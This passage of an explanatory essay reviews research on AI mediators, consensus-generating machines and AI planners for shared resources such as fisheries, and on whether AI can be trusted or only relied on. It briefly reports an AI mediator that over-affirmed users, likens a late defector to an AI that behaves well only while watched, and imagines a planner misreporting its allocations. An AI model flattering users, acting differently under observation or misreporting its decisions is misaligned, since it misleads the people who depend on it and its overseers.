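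Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues by how much they cared about each, and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a deal that served those priorities. The buyer put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its review up. The average seller put 38.9 on refusing the refund and 30.3 on having the review removed. If the buyer gets the refund and the seller gets the review removed, those two issues yield a combined 87.3 points, compared with 52.9 if the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up. A good mediator helps people notice such trades. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's points, which a mediator in a real dispute would have to find out by asking.

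The AI mediator reduced negative emotion in sellers' messages. Anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 before it stepped in to 0.18 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human mediators produced no significant drop. To check whether anger simply faded by itself after a peak, the researchers marked the points where the AI would have intervened in disputes without a mediator. They found no significant drop there either.

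However, another language model did the scoring. Hale and Gratch compared its scores for 50 messages with human ratings and found moderate agreement on anger, weak agreement on sadness and none on fear. For anger alone, the difference between the three conditions fell just short of statistical significance.

The evidence that the AI mediator helped people find better deals is weaker. Its advantage over human mediators in the two sides' combined points seemed to grow with the room for trades, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .056, against a threshold of .05). The AI mediator suggested trades at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators, which may explain the better deals, if they were real. Someone walked away without settling in 47.3 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54.2 per cent with no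 mediator and 58.0 per cent with a human one, but chance could easily account for these differences.

These results all come from text chats with a machine opponent, so they may not apply to disputes between two angry people. Hale and Gratch also stress that a mediator must not impose a solution. Their mediator, unlike an AI arbitrator, could not impose one, and judging by the number of people who walked away, participants seem to have been free to refuse. But a mediator that keeps proposing specific deals has more influence over the outcome than one that mainly helps people talk.

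AI could also help before the parties meet. Mediators often skip the preparatory conversation with each side for lack of time or money. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had 20 students prepare for a dispute between flatmates with an AI system and 18 with professional mediators. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose in both groups. But the AI system affirmed students' statements about twice as often as the professionals did. Afterwards, its students attached slightly more importance to their demands than before, while the professionals' students attached less. The researchers then told the system to challenge people more. With 22 new students, it affirmed statements no more often than the professionals had, but the increase in trust was no longer statistically significant. The students only reported how they felt straight after the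 conversation, and none went on to negotiate, so the study cannot show whether the preparation helped.

### Consensus as a target

The Habermas Machine searches for the statement that a group will endorse most, and some critics think this is the wrong goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator would produce, and whom it would include. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe as saying that Habermas himself did not argue for organising deliberation to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design narrows what counts as political, oversimplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role.

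Their objection has force because deliberation normally requires people to give one another reasons and answer for them. In the experiments, participants could not question or try to persuade one another. Selecting statements for broad endorsement can also favor vague ones. Every crew in the bay could endorse a statement that the fishery should be managed fairly and sustainably without settling who has to catch less. When people disagree because their interests conflict, a statement they can all sign may only hide the conflict.

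Defenders can reply that the machine only makes proposals, which people can criticise, revise and reject. Tessler and colleagues described its role this way in 2026. They added that a statement can be useful without expressing consensus. It could record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would give members an agenda for a vote or a negotiation. The 2024 experiments support this reply, since critiques changed the text in the minority's favour.

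However, the experiments gave people less power than the reply suggests. Participants could rate a statement poorly, but they could not put their own text to the vote, and their final choice was between two texts the machine had written. A right to reject also protects people less when they misunderstand what they are judging. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) suggest in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, without understanding the design choices behind it.

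A better procedure could correct these faults. Zaghouani proposes that people be able to veto the final text and challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and that every draft list the conflicts it leaves unresolved. His proposal still needs testing, but it would make the right to reject part of the process.

A veto would not make up for the lack of direct conversation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private, written mediation does little to build the trust and empathy that can develop when people meet, and that a policy may fail if the people who agreed to it don't trust one another. This matters especially for a commons, where a crew that has endorsed a quota will keep to it only if it expects the other crews to do the same. Neither the Habermas Machine experiments nor the research on the jersey disputes followed people long enough to see whether they kept an agreement.

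## The case that users should govern their own commons

Even after the crews agree on a quota, somebody has to watch the landings and deal with cheats. Elinor Ostrom studied communities that did this for themselves, sometimes for generations. People who draw on her work accept that a commons needs rules and penalties, but they want its users to write and enforce them.

### What Ostrom found

Users can govern a commons without a government, although many scholars and officials took Hardin's essay to mean that they would ruin it. Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and found enough detail to compare 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. No government managed any of the fishing groups, but 33 had their own rules about who could fish where and how. The other 11 had no organisation. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems, and 18 of those (72 per cent)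 performed well. Governments ran 12. Ostrom says that seven of these performed well, which would be 58 per cent, but gives the share as 40 per cent. Both figures are lower than the farmers' share.

Later research in Nepal, which allowed for environmental differences between irrigation systems, found that farmers who ran their own canals kept them in better repair, grew more rice and shared the water more equally. But these comparisons cannot prove that self-government causes success, because villages that already cooperate well may be more likely to run their own canals.

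Ostrom at first hoped to identify the specific rules that successful communities used. But her team had recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take, and the rules that were associated with success varied from place to place. She therefore looked for broader features that lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked, and in 1990 she published eight "design principles". Other researchers later reviewed more than 100 studies of the principles, found that two-thirds supported them, and refined the wording.

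### An AI planner against the eight principles

The table applies the principles to the AI planner from the pool game, whose allocations were binding.

| Design principle | The AI planner in the pool game |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Met, because the researchers fixed the group and the pool |
| 2. Rules suit local conditions, and people's costs are in proportion to their benefits | Partly met: the planner responded to the state of the pool, but it had trained on only one pool size and growth rate |
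| 3. Most of the people affected can help make and change the rules | Not met |
| 4. Users, or people who answer to them, monitor the resource and each other's conduct | Half met: the planner saw everything but did not answer to the players |
| 5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders | Partly met: exclusions were short, but no rule made them rise |
| 6. Users can settle conflicts quickly, cheaply and locally | Not met |
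| 7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules | Not tested, because the players had no such right |
| 8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, several layers of organisation share the work | Not tested, because there was one pool and one manager |

The planner's main strength is monitoring, which takes up a lot of a community's time. People have to walk the canal or count the catch, whereas the planner had data on what every player returned in every round. Monitoring matters, since in a comparison of 178 groups of forest users, foresters rated forests as denser where the groups monitored more. The planner's penalties were also mild, and a designer could easily make them grow with repeated offences.

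It falls short on power, because the players could not change its rule, appeal against an exclusion or dismiss it.

An AI system could still serve as a monitor. Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan (2023) note in *The Commons*, a review of the field, that people who do not use a resource can monitor it effectively, and that monitoring introduced from outside also works if the users accept it. The crews could use an AI system to count landings, as they might hire a warden, provided they could also remove it. But Agrawal and colleagues also count users' participation among the most important local influences on how well people govern a commons, and a planner with binding powers leaves users little room to participate.

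A system that doesn't meet some of Ostrom's principles may still work. She derived them by comparing cases and later wrote that "best practices" might have been a better name. To test whether it matters who makes a rule, researchers need to keep the rule the same and change only who chose it.

### The same fine, chosen or imposed

In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman describe an experiment with 276 students at Brown University. In groups of four, the students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each time with a partner drawn at random from the group. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. By the tenth round, only about 7 per cent were cooperating.

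Each group then voted on a fine of 12 points for anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cuts the defector's earnings from 60 to 48, so cooperating now earns more against a cooperator (50), but defecting still earns more against a defector (40 instead of 10). A player has to be about 94 per cent sure that the partner will cooperate for cooperating to earn more on average, so the fine only works if players expect it to make others cooperate.

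A computer then chose at random whether to count the group's votes. If the votes didn't count, it also chose at random whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether there would be a fine and whether the vote or the computer had decided it.

A group that votes for a fine probably contains more people who want to cooperate, and they might have cooperated more under any arrangement. This had been a problem for earlier research. The random override let Dal Bó and colleagues solve it by comparing people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated in the next round if their group had chosen it, compared with 58 per cent if the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against it, about 42 per cent cooperated in both cases.

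Players also learn from a successful vote that others in the group want the fine, which could by itself make cooperating seem safer. The researchers therefore ran more sessions, with 148 new students, in which they told some players under an imposed fine that at least two of the four group members had voted for it. Of the players who had voted for the fine and heard this, 62.5 per cent cooperated. The researchers estimate that learning how others voted explains only about a fifth of the advantage of choosing the fine over having it imposed.

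This is good evidence that choosing a rule can make people more willing to follow it, but most of the benefit came from the fine itself. Cooperation was about 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to the fine, 14 to the group having chosen it, and 4 to differences between the people in the two sets of groups. They also compared groups whose votes had tied, so that chance decided the outcome. Cooperation over the remaining rounds was 52 per cent under a chosen fine and 44 per cent under an imposed one, but only 11 tied groups faced a fine, and the difference could be due to chance.

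The effect may also depend on the kind of task. *The Democracy Effect* describes a different method of analysis that confirms the result in the 2010 prisoner's dilemma data. But the same method showed no effect in an experiment where people's pay for working at a task did not depend on anyone else's effort. In a commons everyone's income depends on the others, so the prisoner's dilemma result is probably more relevant.

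The planner's defenders can point out that the imposed fine came from what amounted to a coin toss, and that people might accept a rule more readily from a planner with a record of success. A community that governs itself can also choose badly. In the experiment, 47 per cent of the students voted against a fine that could have made all of them better off. In a review of such experiments, Dal Bó reports that support for efficient rules may depend on how well voters understand the situation.

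### A rule from outside in rural Colombia

For *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) recruited 112 villagers who live off a commons in three rural areas of Colombia to play a game in groups of eight. In each round, every villager chose how many months of the year to spend gathering firewood, from none to eight. Gathering paid the person who did it, but it eroded the soil and spoiled the water that all eight drank. The stakes were real because the villagers faced similar conflicts in daily life and earned, on average, a little more than a day's minimum wage.

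Suppose seven villagers gather for two months each. The eighth earns the most, 776 points, by gathering for the full eight months. Stopping after three months would lower this to 652, a loss of 124, but raise the earnings of each of the others from 535 to 606, a combined gain of 497. The group does best if everyone gathers for one month, but purely selfish players would settle at six months each.

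At first the villagers could not talk and faced no rule, and they spent an average of four to four and a half months gathering. The researchers then let nine groups talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still could not talk, but faced a new rule that nobody should gather for more than one month. Each player had a one-in-sixteen chance of being inspected each round, and the fine was 100 points for every month over the limit.

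The average fell below two months in the first round under the rule, then climbed as players learned how rarely anyone paid a fine. In the last three rounds it was 4.1 months, about the same as before the rule. The groups that could talk averaged 3.5 months and stayed close to that level. By the end they were earning about 26 per cent more than the regulated groups.

Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule "crowded out" concern for the group. They measured restraint as how many fewer months a villager chose to spend gathering than would have paid that villager best, given the others' choices. Restraint fell from 3.5 months just before the rule to 1.7 at the end in the regulated groups, but rose from 3.2 to 4.4 in the groups that talked.

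However, the regulated villagers' restraint fell mainly because the risk of a fine lowered the most profitable amount of gathering, bringing it closer to what they were already doing, and not because they gathered much more. The evidence for crowding out is that they failed to cut back when the fine gave them an extra reason to. This interpretation assumes that they judged the risk of a fine accurately, which is hard to do with a one-in-sixteen chance.

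The earnings support the researchers' interpretation better, with one exception. In four of the five regulated groups, average earnings fell from 373 to 296 points a round. The fifth group kept close to the limit and earned 641, almost the maximum. With so few groups, this exception is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that some communities adopt an outside rule as their own.

The researchers deliberately made enforcement weak because government rules in such places are usually weakly enforced. An AI planner that monitors every catch and controls every allocation is a different kind of regulator, so the Colombian result does not show that it would fail. The experiment also had no group that could both talk and had a rule. Cardenas and colleagues suggest that letting local people help make a regulation might prevent the damage, but they did not test this.

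### What a community could lose

If the crews held back only because the planner was monitoring them, the bay would be in danger as soon as the monitoring stopped. Their loss of restraint might not matter much if the planner never broke down and its operator never withdrew it.

Agrawal and colleagues explain how communities acquire restraint. Neighbours deal with each other repeatedly and in many parts of life, so a reputation for keeping promises is worth having. The Nepalese farmers who ran their own canals met every year, agreed on rules, appointed monitors and penalised rule-breakers. If a planner allocated the water, the farmers would have less to settle at those meetings and might lose the habit of reaching agreements. They might also forget how the canal behaves in a dry year and which neighbours need watching.

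The damage could spread to other problems. Cardenas and colleagues suggest, without evidence from their own experiment, that a village whose public spirit has weakened over firewood may find it harder to deal with household waste. For AI planners there is no evidence either way, because the experiments measured cooperation only while the planner was active.

### The comparison nobody has made

The AI planners did better than several simpler methods, but none of those methods was self-government, which is what Ostrom's followers recommend. The players could not govern themselves because they could not talk or vote.

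In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less the more it was used. The group would have earned the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource, but theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64. Anonymous players who could not talk put in even more. When players could talk face to face between rounds, they often agreed on a limit and kept to it, although nothing forced them to.

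Penalties without discussion worked less well. When players could pay to fine each other, they used the resource less, but they imposed so many fines that the cost cancelled much of the benefit. Groups that could talk and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the maximum after the fines were subtracted. Because those groups chose their system freely, some of their success may reflect the kind of people in them. Dal Bó and colleagues designed their random override to solve this problem.

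These figures don't show whether an AI planner would have done better, because the games differ. Ostrom's players took from the resource as they liked, while the players in the pool game waited for an allocation. The planner experiments show that AI can help people who have no way to organise themselves, but not that a planner should replace a village council. The finding is useful because many users of a large aquifer or an ocean fishery will never meet.

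### Where self-government may not reach

Ostrom's critics reply that few modern commons resemble the ones she studied, such as a Nepalese canal. The Community Data Science Collective's *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons* points out that the people in her cases lived side by side for years, expected their grandchildren to inherit the land, and were fairly similar in wealth, skills and background. Members of an online community live all over the world, may not use their real names, and can leave whenever they like, so a good reputation is worth less to them.

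The Community Data Science Collective adds that Ostrom chose those cases because they had lasted. But she also compared them with failures, and the later review covered both failed and successful systems, so the principles avoid the serious weakness of resting on survivors alone.

Size is a harder problem. Eight villagers can settle a lot in three minutes, but if 1,000 people each spoke for three minutes, the meeting would last 50 hours. Voting is faster, but a single vote often decides the outcome among four voters and almost never does among 10,000, so people in large groups may feel less that they chose the rule. Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear how far their result applies to whole states or nations.

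For global commons such as the atmosphere, Agrawal and colleagues report that researchers favour "polycentric" governance over a single world authority. In a polycentric system, many bodies at different levels make decisions and coordinate them under shared rules. The crews might govern their own bay, for example, while an association of bays sets catch limits for fish that migrate between bays, and governments negotiate over the open sea. Ostrom's eighth principle describes this arrangement. Polycentric governance keeps many decisions close to the people affected, but few fishers would take part in the negotiations between governments.

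The evidence for AI planners does not cover this scale either, although this is where a planner looks most attractive, because no meeting could include everyone and no person could follow all the data. The human experiments had groups of four and sixteen, smaller than many of the communities Ostrom studied.

### Software that carries out the users' rules

Pitt and Diaconescu, in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, propose combining automation with self-government. The users decide who belongs, how to share the resource and how to penalize rule-breakers. The software tracks members, checks compliance, applies the penalties and reports how fair the results are, and the users change the rules if they dislike those results.

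When people disagree about how to divide a scarce resource fairly, software can rank them separately by each standard they recognise, such as need or effort, and combine the rankings using weights they have set. Suppose three crews all want an extra day at sea. Crew A ranks first on need, B second and C third, while the order for effort is C, B, A. First place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. If the crews have given need a weight of 0.7 and effort a weight of 0.3, A scores 1.4, B scores 1.0 and C scores 0.6, so A gets the day. If the crews later swap the weights, C gets it.

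The evidence so far comes from tests on software agents, programs that stand in for people. In one set of tests, researchers turned the first six of Ostrom's principles into formal logic that a computer could run. The more principles they included, the better the agents sustained their shared resource and kept their members. In another, the agents voted on the weights, and allocations that looked very unequal at any one moment evened out over time. These tests show that such rules can run as code, but not whether people would accept the results.

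Pitt and Diaconescu suggest trying the idea with households that have solar panels or small wind turbines. The households would pool their electricity, and the software would distribute it and coordinate cuts in consumption when there was a risk of a power failure. They acknowledge they do not know how well the approach would work with large and varied populations. A person may also belong to several communities with incompatible ideas of fairness, and constant adjustments may upset people who prefer a stable arrangement, even a slightly unfair one.

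This kind of system does much better than the pool planner on Ostrom's third and fourth principles, although users who cannot read code still depend on whoever maintains it. It doesn't stop a community from choosing bad rules, as nearly half of Dal Bó's students wanted to do. A trained planner could help by searching for good rules and showing users what each would probably do. A community could vote on a rule like the simple one distilled from the pool planner, and if the Brown University result carries over, people would follow it more willingly because they had chosen it.

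### An experiment that would decide

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare an AI planner with people who can organise themselves. They could recruit people who depend on a real commons, as Cardenas and colleagues did, and give every group the same shared resource to draw from. In the first set of groups, members would talk, vote on rules and fine each other without any AI. The second set would have a planner with binding powers. The third would vote on whether to adopt the same planner, and researchers would override some votes at random to separate the effect of choosing the planner from the effect of having it. The fourth would write their own rules and have software carry them out.

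The groups should range from eight people to at least several hundred, and they should play for months. Partway through, the resource should start to recover more slowly, as a fishery might after a warm year. Near the end, the researchers should switch off all the software and let the groups continue without it.

If Ostrom's followers are right, the self-governing groups will earn at least as much as those under an imposed planner, and they will cope best after the software is removed. The planner will outperform even groups that can talk and vote if its defenders are right, and its lead will grow with group size. Self-government might also do better among eight people but worse among 800, in which case the two sides would have to work out at what size a community should start to hand over decisions, and which ones it should keep.

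## The case that machines can be relied on but not trusted

A community that hands anything over to a planner becomes vulnerable to someone or something. The philosophers who would reserve trust for the people and institutions behind the machine accept that machines can be useful. The mediator in the two-crew fishery, for example, secured cooperation without any goodwill, because both crews knew its rule. The philosophers' argument is about who has to answer to the crews if the machine fails them.

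### The argument from betrayal

The argument runs as follows:

1. A person you trust can betray you, but a thing you merely rely on can only disappoint you.
2. Only an agent capable of goodwill or responsibility can betray you.
3. AI systems are capable of neither.
4. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, and talk of trusting them shifts responsibility away from those who build and run them.

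The first premise goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits, not his goodwill. People can also keep relying on someone after they stop trusting them. If a poisoner has tampered with food in a shop, customers may no longer trust one another but still rely on the new security guards to deter poisoners.

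Baier wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that many later philosophers misread her as saying that every breach of trust is a betrayal. A friend who forgets to collect you from the station has let you down, but "betrayal" is too strong a word. Including these lesser failures makes the first premise more plausible, but it doesn't help the case for trusting machines, since Kant's neighbours could not even complain that he had let them down.

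For the second and third premises, *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) considers three accounts of trust. On the affective account, we expect the person we trust to act out of goodwill towards us. On the normative account, we expect them to honour a commitment, and they deserve blame if they don't. On the rational account, we simply predict what they will do from their past conduct. An AI system can satisfy only the rational account, which Ryan says describes reliance rather than trust. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, but if they know his motive, he cannot betray them.

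Ryan also discusses a story by Tavani about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, and the robot won't drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no choice.

Ryan limits his argument to "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks. A language model that can draft a statement on almost any political question is less narrow than most of his examples. But his premises are about feeling and responsibility, so a wider range of abilities would not by itself refute them.

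The second premise is easier to attack. The philosophers Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and hold that goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that, in their view, an AI system's obligations come from its functions, which depend on what its designers intended and what it has successfully done in the past. A planner designed to keep a fishery going would be trustworthy if it was strongly disposed to do that.

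This account explains how we can say that a machine ought to do something, but it leaves open whose purposes the machine serves. A planner designed to maximise the total catch might fulfil its function perfectly while ruining one crew, and that crew would have a complaint against whoever chose the function.

### Who bears the loss

Ryan's main practical worry is that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. An expert group advising the European Commission wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations around it. Ryan prefers the term "reliable AI". A buyer on eBay, for instance, relies on the website to process a payment but trusts the company to deal with fraud.

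Against this, Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies are already held responsible for products that behave in unintended ways. If faulty software in a self-driving car causes a crash, the manufacturer cannot excuse itself by saying that the car made the decision. Ryan accepts that liability may make companies more cautious, and thinks it should.

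There is some evidence that people feel less responsible when a machine is involved. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews several relevant experiments. In simulated flight tasks, people made more errors with AI recommendations than without them. In a simulated drone strike, people with AI assistance felt less responsible for their decisions. But these experiments compared people with and without AI help, so they do not show that the word "trustworthy" makes people feel less responsible. They also concern users, whereas Ryan worries mostly about companies.

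Codreanu (2026), in *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking who pays when a system is wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case in New York, a lawyer relied on material that a language model had made up. The court could punish the lawyer but not the model, which had no licence, money or reputation to lose. Codreanu argues that relying on AI makes sense only if

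value of the information − cost of consulting the system − expected loss left with people > 0

Suppose a skipper has an AI delegate bid for fishing quota. Its bids add £500 to the season's profit, and supervising it takes £100 worth of time. There is also a one-in-fifty chance that it breaks a rule and the skipper is fined £30,000, an expected loss of £600. On average, the skipper is £200 worse off. If the company that supplies the delegate had to pay half of any fine, the skipper would be £100 better off on average.

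However, the skipper and the company together would still lose £200. Sharing the loss makes them better off overall only if it leads the company to prevent errors. If the company halved the risk to one in a hundred, together they would gain £100. Codreanu recommends audit trails, logs that nobody can edit, and named people responsible for each system, partly because they help an organisation find and repair mistakes sooner.

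Codreanu claims that the result is negative for many high-stakes uses, but gives no measurements and acknowledges that the framework still needs testing. The planner's lack of a stake can also be an advantage, because a human manager who owns a boat in the bay may be tempted to favour it. But the planner also has nothing to lose from a bad allocation, so someone else must have a reason to correct it.

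Moving trust from the machine to the institution is a problem if the company behaves well only because it fears paying damages. It then resembles the sexist employer, and by Ryan's reasoning the crews rely on it without trusting it. Ryan accepts that people can trust organisations, but that requires more than liability. Baier's example of the shopkeeper suggests that reliance and trust can go together, since customers rely on his concern for profit and also trust him to want them unharmed. The crews might have grounds to trust the company if it acted against its own interests by reporting a fault that nobody else would have found.

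### Trust as checking less

Other philosophers reject the idea that trust must involve goodwill. In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) reply to Hatherley's argument that medical AI is not a proper object of trust. They object to assuming from the start that trust is a relation between humans. According to *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, they hold that trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it with less monitoring and control of what makes it reliable. A doctor who re-examines every scan the algorithm has read uses the algorithm without trusting it, but if she re-examines only one scan in twenty, she trusts it to a considerable degree.

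*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) calls this "trust as anti-monitoring" and connects a system's trustworthiness with how much monitoring it needs in use. The definition is practical because an observer can see how often someone checks without knowing what either party thinks or feels, an advantage Perret and colleagues emphasise in their model of trust between players.

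Baier would have agreed with part of this. In her 1991 lectures, *Trust*, she called trust "an alternative to vigilance". But she also wrote that trustworthiness is more than the dependability of "a well-programmed robot". When we trust people, we let them decide how best to look after something we care about, and wait to see how they do. A husband who has told his bank to send his wife flowers every birthday is dependable, but he has stopped using his judgement on her behalf. So the two sides agree that trust means checking less, but disagree about whether the reason has to be the other party's goodwill.

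A planner like the one in the pool game fits awkwardly into Baier's contrast. It had a good deal of discretion, since it decided when to exclude a player and when to make a generous offer, but it didn't care about anyone. The climber's rope is a poor comparison for such a system because a rope makes no choices.

Defining trust as reduced checking has a weakness too. People who don't trust a system may still stop checking it because they are tired, lack the skill, or have an operator who won't let them see the data. A crew that cannot inspect the planner checks it as little as a crew that trusts it completely. Perret and colleagues avoid this problem because the players in their model can always check by giving up some of their payoff.

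Checking a partner's moves less often can protect cooperation from honest mistakes. If two players each copy the other's last move, one accidental defection can set off a long run of retaliation. A player who checks only occasionally will often miss the mistake and keep cooperating. In the model, this kind of trust still helped cooperation when players made mistakes in up to 10 per cent of their moves.

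But players can also check too rarely. When Perret and colleagues reduced the checks on a trusted partner from one round in four to one in 25, cooperation rose in two milder games but fell in the prisoner's dilemma. With the rarer checks, a partner who waited to be trusted before defecting could cheat for up to 25 rounds on average, instead of about four. A commons resembles the prisoner's dilemma more than the milder games, so the model supports occasional checks but not very rare ones.

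These figures come from a mathematical model of two players, in which the checking rate never changes and lost trust never returns, so a fishing community can't use them to decide how often to inspect its planner. Perret and colleagues compare the late defector to an AI system that behaves well only while its developers are watching. A more ordinary danger with a planner is that its operator changes its goal once the crews have stopped checking.

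### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Researchers who study organisations usually explain trust with a model that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a party you cannot monitor or control. That willingness depends on whether you think the party can do the job (ability), wants to benefit you (benevolence), and keeps to values you accept (integrity).

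Mayer has since helped apply the model to AI. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer imagine a bank whose system favours married mortgage applicants. A married couple who think this is unfair could rate the system high on benevolence, because it helps people like them, but low on integrity. Similarly, a crew might welcome a planner that gives it extra quota while thinking the planner treats others badly.

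Singh and Mayer judge a system together with the organisation that uses it. They say that attributing benevolence to the software alone would hide what people and organisations contribute. Their view is close to Ryan's, although they are willing to use the word "trust". They find reliance too weak a notion for their purpose, since people may rely on a system only because they have no alternative.

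Singh and Mayer's scorecard rates a system on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, with questions about ability, benevolence and integrity under each. One question is whether the system gives truthful justifications for its decisions. They suggest adding up the answers, which seems risky because a planner that predicts fish stocks very well but misreports how it divides them could still get a respectable total.

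People's judgements about trust don't closely follow the philosophers' distinctions. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Sceptics can accept this finding, because people can be wrong about what deserves their trust. What people say about trust may also differ from what they do. In another preprint, participants in several cultures reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. Questionnaires are therefore weak evidence of how carefully people would check a system, and this includes those that recorded students' growing trust in an AI mediator.

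Everett and colleagues report that people are less likely to see an AI system's unfair decision as unjust when they gain from it. The crews that do best under an AI planner may therefore be the last to ask for it to be inspected.

### What the crews should do differently

If the sceptics are right, the crews should question the institution that runs the planner. They need to know who chose the planner's goal, who can change it, and who will compensate a crew that loses a season through a faulty allocation. On the other view, they should ask when they can safely check less, which depends on the planner's record, the effort checking takes and the damage an undetected error could do.

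The two approaches often lead to the same advice. Suppose the planner has worked well for ten years, and then the owner of the largest fleet buys the company that operates it. A sceptic and someone who defines trust as reduced checking would both tell the crews to start checking again. The sceptic would say that the crews' trust in the old company does not carry over to the new owner. The other would say that the old record no longer predicts much if the new owner can change the planner's goal.

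The two sides are more likely to disagree about a planner whose maker has gone out of business and which now runs on free software. A long record of good allocations might justify checking it less, but no one outside the community would answer for a failure. The sceptics would want the crews to appoint someone to do so before the next season. The other view allows this, because a community can define trust as reduced checking and still insist that an identifiable person answer for mistakes. Ryan's demand for responsibility is therefore stronger than his claim about the meaning of "trust", and does not depend on it. The sceptics still have to decide how often to check, since people can also rely on a machine carelessly.

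Both sides can also agree on what to require before giving a machine any discretion. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, a panel of experts defined trust as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task, and agreed to promote only warranted trust. Everett and colleagues likewise think it matters more that a system deserves trust than that people feel it. In the fishery, the crews would need evidence that the planner works in that bay, not only in a game with a pool of flowers. They would also need a record of its allocations that someone independent of the operator can inspect, the power to return to full checking, and a named body that must correct errors and compensate those who lose out because of them.

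## Whether the laboratory results carry over to real use

A planner reliable enough for the crews' bay has to keep following its rule with new people, after conditions change, and when some users try to profit from its mistakes. The AI planners passed a test with new people, and the test was fair because the groups who played under them had no part in their training. There is much less evidence about how the planners handle changed conditions or users who try to exploit them.

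### A mediator that makes mistakes

The mediator in the two-crew fishery always followed its rule. Suppose it now makes one kind of mistake. When only one crew delegates, the mediator should overfish on that crew's behalf, but with probability *e* it holds back.

A crew that overfishes against a delegator used to earn 1. Now it earns 5 when the mediator errs and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*e*. If both crews delegate, each still earns 3. Mutual delegation is therefore stable only if 1 + 4*e* is less than 3, which requires *e* to be below one half.

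By that test, a mediator could fail 40 per cent of the time and both crews would still delegate to it. But the test assumes that each crew is certain the other will delegate. A crew that delegates while its rival overfishes now earns 1 − *e* on average, when it could have earned 1 by overfishing too. Delegating used to be safe, but whether it is the better choice now depends on what the rival does.

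Let *q* be the probability that the rival delegates, and suppose that otherwise it overfishes. Delegating pays more than overfishing when

3*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*) > (1 + 4*e*)*q* + (1 − *q*)

which simplifies to *q* > *e* / (2 − 3*e*).

| Error rate (*e*) | Average earnings from overfishing against a delegator | How likely the rival must be to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | any chance at all |
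| 0.1 | 1.4 | more than 6% |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | more than 20% |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | more than 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | even certainty is not enough |

The confidence a crew needs in its rival rises faster than the error rate. When the error rate quadruples from 0.1 to 0.4, the crew needs more than eight times as much confidence. Each crew's doubts can also increase the other's, because a crew that thinks its rival is having second thoughts has more reason to pull out first. A few well-publicised mistakes could end delegation long before the error rate reaches 0.5.

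An average error rate can also be misleading if people can cause the errors. Suppose the mediator errs in 10 per cent of seasons, always because a boat reported its catch late. A crew that works this out can report late on purpose and earn 5 from overfishing every time, instead of 1.4 on average. To judge whether the mediator deters cheating, the crews need to know how often a clever opponent could make it fail, which tests with honest users do not measure.

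### Small groups, short games, low stakes

The main experiments with people were far smaller and shorter than anything a working commons would involve.

| Setting | People in each group | Duration | What people could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool game with an AI planner | 4 | up to 40 rounds | less than £5 |
| Network game with an AI planner | 16 | 15 rounds, in under half an hour | 0.10 a round for each cooperating neighbour |
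| Habermas Machine | 5 | about 15 minutes per question | no income depended on the statement |
| Jersey dispute with an AI mediator | 1, facing a language model | one text chat | a bonus of up to $3 |
| Firewood game in Colombia, without AI | 8 | one game | a little more than a day's minimum wage |
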